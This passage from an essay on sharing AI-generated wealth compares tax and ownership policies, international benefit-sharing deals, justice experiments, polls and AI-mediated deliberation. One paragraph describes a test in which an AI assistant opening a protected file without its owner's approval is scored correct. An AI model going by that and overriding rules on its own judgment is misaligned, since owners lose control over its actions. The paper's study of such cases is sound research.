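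The comparison assumes that AI software grows faster than human thinking and that, without new policies, capital and skills each remain as unequally spread as they are today. It does not account for how a tax would change people's saving or work.

Under partial automation, some essential tasks still need people. These tasks eventually hold back the rest of the economy, so human work keeps a substantial share of income. Under full automation, almost all income goes to whoever owns the hardware, provided that AI serves human aims. The long-run effect of each policy turns out to be the same in both cases:

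| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, computers or robots, paid out equally | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build computers or robots, with the revenue paid out equally | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land, energy or consumption, paid out equally | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out equally | Unchanged | Unchanged |

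The last row is a "token tax", a charge on each piece of text or other data that an AI model processes. In the short run, it could reduce inequality even more than a tax on capital, because the ownership of AI software is so concentrated. But software is easy to copy, and as it becomes abundant, its share of total income shrinks towards zero, as does the effect of taxing it. A token tax would therefore become less effective at supporting displaced workers as more people came to need the money.

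A basic income fixed at $1,000 would lose about three-fifths of its value relative to average income within a decade if the economy grew by 10% a year. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to income from capital. They suspect that capital owners would lobby against this and would have more reason to hide their wealth under a capital tax than under universal basic capital.

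For displaced workers, owning shares seems safer than receiving the proceeds of a tax, even if the two pay the same at first. Sanders's fund falls between them. Its value would rise with the companies' value, but individuals would own none of its shares, and Congress would decide each year how much to pay them.

The model also shows why people abroad should be wary of inequality statistics. If foreigners own a country's AI and computers, measured inequality among its inhabitants may be lower than if a few inhabitants owned them, but the country as a whole is poorer.

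### Sharing across borders

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how countries with advanced AI could share its benefits and why they might want to. They could share the resources needed to build it, such as computing power and data, give others access to finished systems, or share the money that AI makes. Some supporters want to help poorer countries develop, and others want those countries to have more control over their own technology. Governments may also hope to gain allies or win support for international rules on AI.

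The benefits of AI could be shared as access to a finished system, computing power, or money. Access is quick and cheap to provide, but the company that runs the system can raise the price or cut people off. Computing power gives a country more independence, but it takes years to install and needs electricity and engineers. Money is the most flexible, though a corrupt government may keep it.

Owners and their governments worry most about sharing the systems themselves, since anyone with a complete copy of a powerful model can remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or weapons. Hosting the model on the owner's computers reduces this danger but makes people abroad more dependent on the owner. Contracts could make that dependence less risky by guaranteeing a price and several years' notice before any withdrawal, and a country could buy from more than one supplier.

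Displaced workers at home can object to paying for benefits abroad while they are still worse off than before. Governments could meet much of this objection by restoring these workers' incomes first and funding benefits abroad only from AI profits. Other residents can raise the same objection, but it is weaker because most of them have already gained from AI.

So far the sums under discussion are tiny. In February 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. That is about 40 cents per person in those countries, or roughly a hundredth of what they would receive if Sanders's dividend went to the whole world. People abroad may reasonably say that the fund is welcome but is not a share of the gains.

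### Deals made for advantage

Rich countries may share more if they get something in return. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that join them, and prevent countries outside the agreement from undercutting its safety rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a similar exchange. Most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

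A deal of this kind can satisfy Rawls's criterion of reciprocity even though the rich country is buying safety, which can look like a failure to treat others as equals. The criterion doesn't require generous motives, only terms that the rich country can honestly think reasonable for equals to accept. A shopkeeper who wants to make money can still offer a fair price. A safety agreement also protects people abroad, who would suffer from an AI disaster as much as anyone else.

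Countries might accept a sharing scheme only because they are weak. Suppose a rich country offers each person abroad an income of 12 if their governments accept inspections and agree not to build advanced AI of their own. Without a deal each person gets 9, so the governments will probably sign. But each person would get 10 if there were no advanced AI, and the rich country's own companies have reduced that to 9. Compared with having no advanced AI, the deal gives each person 2 more, while the owner gains well over 1,000. If the other countries had as much power as the rich one, they would surely ask for more, so their signatures do not show that 12 is fair.

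The terms are also one-sided if inspectors visit only the poorer countries. If a rich country says nobody can be trusted to build dangerous AI without supervision, it has to accept supervision itself, or it claims a freedom it denies to others. O'Keefe's proposal is less one-sided because its members also regulate their own companies. The nuclear treaty shows the risk of promises that nobody can enforce. More than 50 years after it took effect, all five nuclear powers still have their weapons, and India has always refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory.

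A purely strategic deal also rewards countries according to the trouble they could cause. A country that might soon build dangerous AI could demand a great deal for agreeing not to, while a very poor country without data centres or engineers would have nothing to bargain with. Its people would get the least even though they need the most, as can happen whenever threat advantage decides the shares. The rich countries could avoid this by offering the same terms to every country that accepts the safety rules, whether or not it could have built dangerous AI. But they would then be rewarding some countries for not building something they couldn't have built anyway, so self-interest could explain why the deal began but not why it includes everyone.

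Once the rich country is so far ahead that no one can threaten it, it has no strategic reason to keep paying. A fixed percentage of AI profits, held by a fund outside the rich country's control, would protect people abroad better than a yearly grant. They should ask for it early, while the rich country still values their cooperation.

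## What people accept when they are asked

Experiments and surveys can show which objections people raise to a way of sharing gains, but not which terms they could reasonably reject, since people may refuse fair terms or accept bad ones because they have no better option.

Contractualists still have reasons to care about this evidence. It can correct their guesses about which losses people mind most, and it helps predict whether a scheme would last, since voters can repeal one they think is unfair. It matters more directly to theorists like Gaus, for whom people's own rankings determine which rules are eligible. Allard and Cova add in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality* that philosophers often rely on premises they consider intuitive, and that surveys can show whether other people share them.

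### Choosing principles without knowing one's place

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), the political scientists Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey ran an experiment to test Rawls's prediction that people behind a veil of ignorance would unanimously choose the difference principle. None of the 29 groups chose it, and 25 chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum income.

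*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes 98 experiments with students in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the basic version, five students learned about four principles for distributing income: maximize the average, maximize the average with a guaranteed minimum, maximize the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom, or maximize the lowest income. They discussed these for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. The experimenters then chose a set of incomes that fitted the group's principle, assigned each student one of them at random, and paid a scaled-down amount in real money.

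Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, about three-quarters chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose the difference principle. Many students worried that people would go hungry without a floor, but also that too high a floor would discourage work.

The groups disagreed about how high the floor should be. The average was between $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, just above the experimenters' poverty line, but $19,700 in Warsaw. A gap that large could change the result in the economy of 100 people. If only the 20 residents count, a floor of 40 selects compensation, but a floor of 72, which is 1.8 times as high, selects national priority.

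Allard and Cova deny that these experiments refute Rawls. He specified what the people behind his veil know and care about, and real students differ from them. The people behind the veil choose for their whole lives without knowing the odds, whereas the students risked a few dollars. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel larger by giving some students $40 and then taking part of it away, but a laboratory experiment can't put someone's life prospects at risk. Allard and Cova conclude that the results do show that people find a mixture of merit and a guaranteed minimum intuitive.

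Later experiments, including some in South Korea and the Philippines, also found little support for the difference principle. In a 2010 experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, about 14% of participants behaved as the principle requires.

But people's choices depend on what they think determines income. Allard and Cova describe a 1993 study by Gregory Mitchell and colleagues, in which participants chose among income distributions for imaginary societies. When effort and talent had little or moderate influence on income, their choices fitted the difference principle. When income depended heavily on merit, they preferred the most efficient distribution. If AI made income depend mainly on owning the machines, people might therefore want more redistribution than the students of the 1980s did.

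People also distinguish between those who cannot work and those who will not. In a 2000 experiment, American liberals and conservatives gave equal help to someone whose employer had gone bankrupt, and both gave less to someone who had lost a job through lack of effort. Most people would probably count workers displaced by AI among those who cannot work, as Lister does.

### Principles for an AI assistant

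Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere got a different result when they applied the veil to AI. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023), reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, people played a tree-harvesting game in which some had much denser woods than others. They chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off player or raise the group's total by helping players in better positions.

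People who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew it. They also mentioned fairness more often and were more likely to stick with their choice after learning how it affected them. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference.

This does not contradict the earlier experiments, because Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a guaranteed minimum as an option. Someone who wants a high average with a decent minimum might well help the worst-off player if the only alternative is helping a richer one. The assistant's help was also a new resource that no player had earned. Gains from AI are partly like this, but people who own the machines would say they built or paid for them, and the game does not test how others respond to that claim.

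People's choices also depend on the type of impartiality they are asked to adopt. Allard and Cova cite a 2013 comparison in which people who divided money as outside observers made more equal choices than people behind a veil of ignorance. Unlike an observer, someone behind a veil has a stake in the outcome and may gamble on being rich. When other researchers asked people which method a society should use to choose its principles, neither was clearly more popular.

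### Whether choosing a principle changes how people work

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested whether people still support a principle once they know who pays for it. Students corrected spelling mistakes in difficult sociology texts, and the experimenters redistributed their earnings. Some groups chose their principle, while the experimenters imposed the usual floor on others. Output rose over three rounds in the groups that had chosen, but not in the others.

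The gain came mainly from students who received transfers. Recipients who agreed with their group's principle went from 2.6 corrections in the first round to 4.9 in the last, while those who disagreed fell from 3.3 to 2.7. This suggests that having a say in the rules can partly offset the discouraging effect of redistribution. But only 44 recipients took part, and they were not randomly assigned to agree or disagree. Having a choice did not significantly change the output of students who paid the taxes, so the result gives little reason to expect a vote to make an AI owner produce more.

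### What the polls asked

The best-known American poll on sharing AI wealth is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. It asked whether they supported a law making AI companies give half their shares to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% among the half of respondents who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the half who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders.

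The difference may be due to chance. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, which implies about 4 points for each half and 5.6 for the difference between the halves. Sanders's name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, whose support was 59% without it and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

The 69% is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks. Only 21% were strongly in favour, and the question had no "unsure" option. On other questions in the survey that offered one, between 33% and 56% chose it. Sanders introduced his bill on the day the poll began, so few people can have known much about it. The question did not mention that pension savers would lose part of their AI shares or that Congress could spend the money on something other than dividends.

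Support is also lower when people see several proposals together. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults who could tick as many of seven options as they liked. Only 40% chose the most popular option, a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for everyone. Free retraining got 37% and easier access to unemployment benefits 36%, while 9% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

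People prefer different forms of sharing depending on the problem they are asked about. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, which is about dividing wealth, most groups preferred a cash payment, though the youngest adults preferred options such as public ownership stakes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked 6,594 people how government should protect Americans from job losses, and 54% chose creating well-paid jobs while only 17% chose direct income support. Blue Rose also tests political messages for Democrats, but even among Kamala Harris voters, only 21% preferred income support. Many displaced workers might therefore object to national priority if it left them without work, even though it would pay them 90.

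Some polls mention costs, but usually costs to someone else. Blue Rose found that 58% would put help for displaced workers first even if it limited technology companies' profits, while 20% would put incentives for those companies first. People who own few shares give up little by choosing to help workers. Fathom's *AI Governance*, based on a spring 2026 survey, found 71% support for a public wealth fund. But when people rated what mattered for a good future with AI, wider access and public investment came near the bottom, and child safety and accountability near the top.

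### People abroad and the cost of including them

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked 1,041 people in 64 countries, including some that are not rich, how they would share wealth from AI.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Which society would you prefer if AI did most tasks? | Guaranteed jobs, 52% | Guaranteed income, 39% |
| What should your community get if AI automates many jobs? | Free public services, 57% | Cash, 10% |
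| How should a global AI fund deliver its help? | Cash sent straight to people, 67% | Government grants or better public services, 9% |
| Why should people share the benefits? | AI uses shared human knowledge, 46% | Compensation for lost jobs, 32% |

The answers about services and cash seem to conflict. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56% of respondents distrusted their own government. If so, people abroad could object to a fund that paid their governments, even if they were happy with the amount.

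The answers to the last question give some support to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from shared knowledge, though fewer than half of the respondents chose that reason. Only 13% chose payment for personal data used in training. When asked who should come first, 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. This favours global priority over a scheme that only compensates people for losses.

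The survey is weak evidence of what the world's poorest people think, because the Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants online and two-thirds of them were under 35. The project describes the survey as a structured dialogue rather than a representative poll.

We also need to know whether people in rich countries would accept the cost of sharing AI's benefits with other countries. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% expected it to narrow, but this does not show that they would pay to prevent a wider gap. The best evidence on willingness to pay is about other policies. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, found that three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported a global climate scheme that would transfer money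 to poorer countries, even though they understood what it would cost them.

Fabre (2025) surveyed 12,001 people in 11 countries for *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*. When respondents used a tool to redesign the world's income distribution, nearly half chose a distribution that would make them poorer, and fewer than a tenth chose one that would make them richer. In another task, they divided the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses and on average gave 17.5% to public services in low-income countries.

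If Americans gave the same share of the dividend that Sanders's office projects, each would give about $180 a year, which would provide about $98 for each of the 625 million people in those countries. That is well short of equal shares worldwide, but far more than any government now proposes. But the choices were hypothetical, and hardly anyone mentioned global inequality when Fabre first asked what concerned them. A politician could probably propose such a transfer without losing most voters, but could not count on them to defend it when money was short.

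### Citizens' assemblies and AI mediators

A poll records what people think before they have heard the other side. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that resembles the population hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and a year later 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. But an assembly's recommendations may not persuade people who took no part in the discussion. In 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that grew out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the assembly's wording.

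An assembly on AI could hear from displaced workers, pension savers and investors, and could compare schemes and their costs. A national assembly would leave out people abroad unless its organisers invited them, and even a global one could include only a tiny fraction of those affected.

AI may allow many more people to take part in deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines these predictions to choose one statement. The members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

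Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. These results are useful, but supporting a statement is much easier than accepting a loss. The libertarian, the Rawlsian, the cosmopolitan and the utilitarian could all agree that "everyone should benefit from AI" and still rank the arrangements as before. Designing a mediator to produce agreement encourages statements that leave out the numbers they disagree about.

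*Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish and colleagues (2023), avoids some of this vagueness by using several statements to represent a population. In a test about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans felt mostly or perfectly represented by a list of five statements. Such a list would show a government what people disagree about, but the government would still have to choose between their views.

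### Agreements that an AI simulates

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system should estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to, without necessarily asking them. Because this takes time and computing power, the system should choose a method that suits the case. It can follow an existing rule in routine situations, simulate a negotiation in unusual or important ones, and sometimes bring real people together.

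In the formal version, the ideal agreement is Nash's bargaining solution, the one with the largest product of everyone's gains. The system picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses. A slow simulation is therefore worthwhile only if what it reveals about people's interests is likely to improve the agreement by more than the penalty.

Levine and colleagues tested this on 240 cases, such as whether an AI assistant should open a protected file when its owner cannot be reached. In half of them, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone involved. Language models told to follow rules did badly on these harder cases and well on the rest. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly all of both kinds right but wrote the longest answers, and models told to choose between the two methods fell in between. But the researchers had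 decided the correct answers, so the test shows that the models can reproduce the researchers' judgement, not that they can predict what affected people would accept.

The approach would also have the baseline problem if someone used it to divide the gains from AI. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but they measure each person's gain against her best outside option. If that option is the market, even a perfect simulation would leave the displaced workers with 30, as Nash's solution does. Levine and colleagues note that their framework could use a different standard, such as Scanlon's.

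Gabriel and Franklin both worked on the proposal by Levine and colleagues, but in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* they ask how well resource-rational contractualism captures the insights of philosophical contractualism. They suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. This would help with the baseline, since impartial people would have no reason to give the owner more just because he can do without a deal. But the system would then need a view about what impartiality requires, and the experiments with veils and observers suggest that the answer depends on the method.

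Simulation is also less reliable for finding terms everyone can accept than for predicting a majority. Suppose five of 100 people have a serious objection to a scheme, and a model correctly predicts whether each person objects 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five, and it will wrongly predict objections from about ten of the others. These errors would hardly matter in a majority vote, but a single missed objection can change the verdict under Scanlon's test. Models are also likely to make more mistakes about people who have written little online, including many of the people abroad.

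Even an accurate simulation does not give anyone's consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". On Scanlon's view, a simulation can still help justify a principle, because a principle depends on reasons rather than actual agreement, and a simulation may reveal a reason that everyone had overlooked. But that reason is then what justifies the terms to a displaced worker. Telling her that a simulation of her agreed adds nothing, and if she objects to something the simulation left out, her objection counts regardless of the simulated agreement.

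Forst would also object that an owner who relies on simulated workers presumes to speak for the real ones. The real workers would have good reason to be suspicious if the owner's company had built the model. In Verasight's June survey, 43% of Americans thought AI companies designed their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. Some people are more willing to let AI decide for them. In another survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6% of 1,103 people in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But these people cannot authorise AI to decide for the others.

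A simulation is easier to defend if the people it represents can see its assumptions about them, correct it and reject the result. People who will be born in 2100 cannot do any of this, but a model that looks for neglected objections may be better than leaving them unrepresented, as long as nobody treats a failure to find objections as their agreement.
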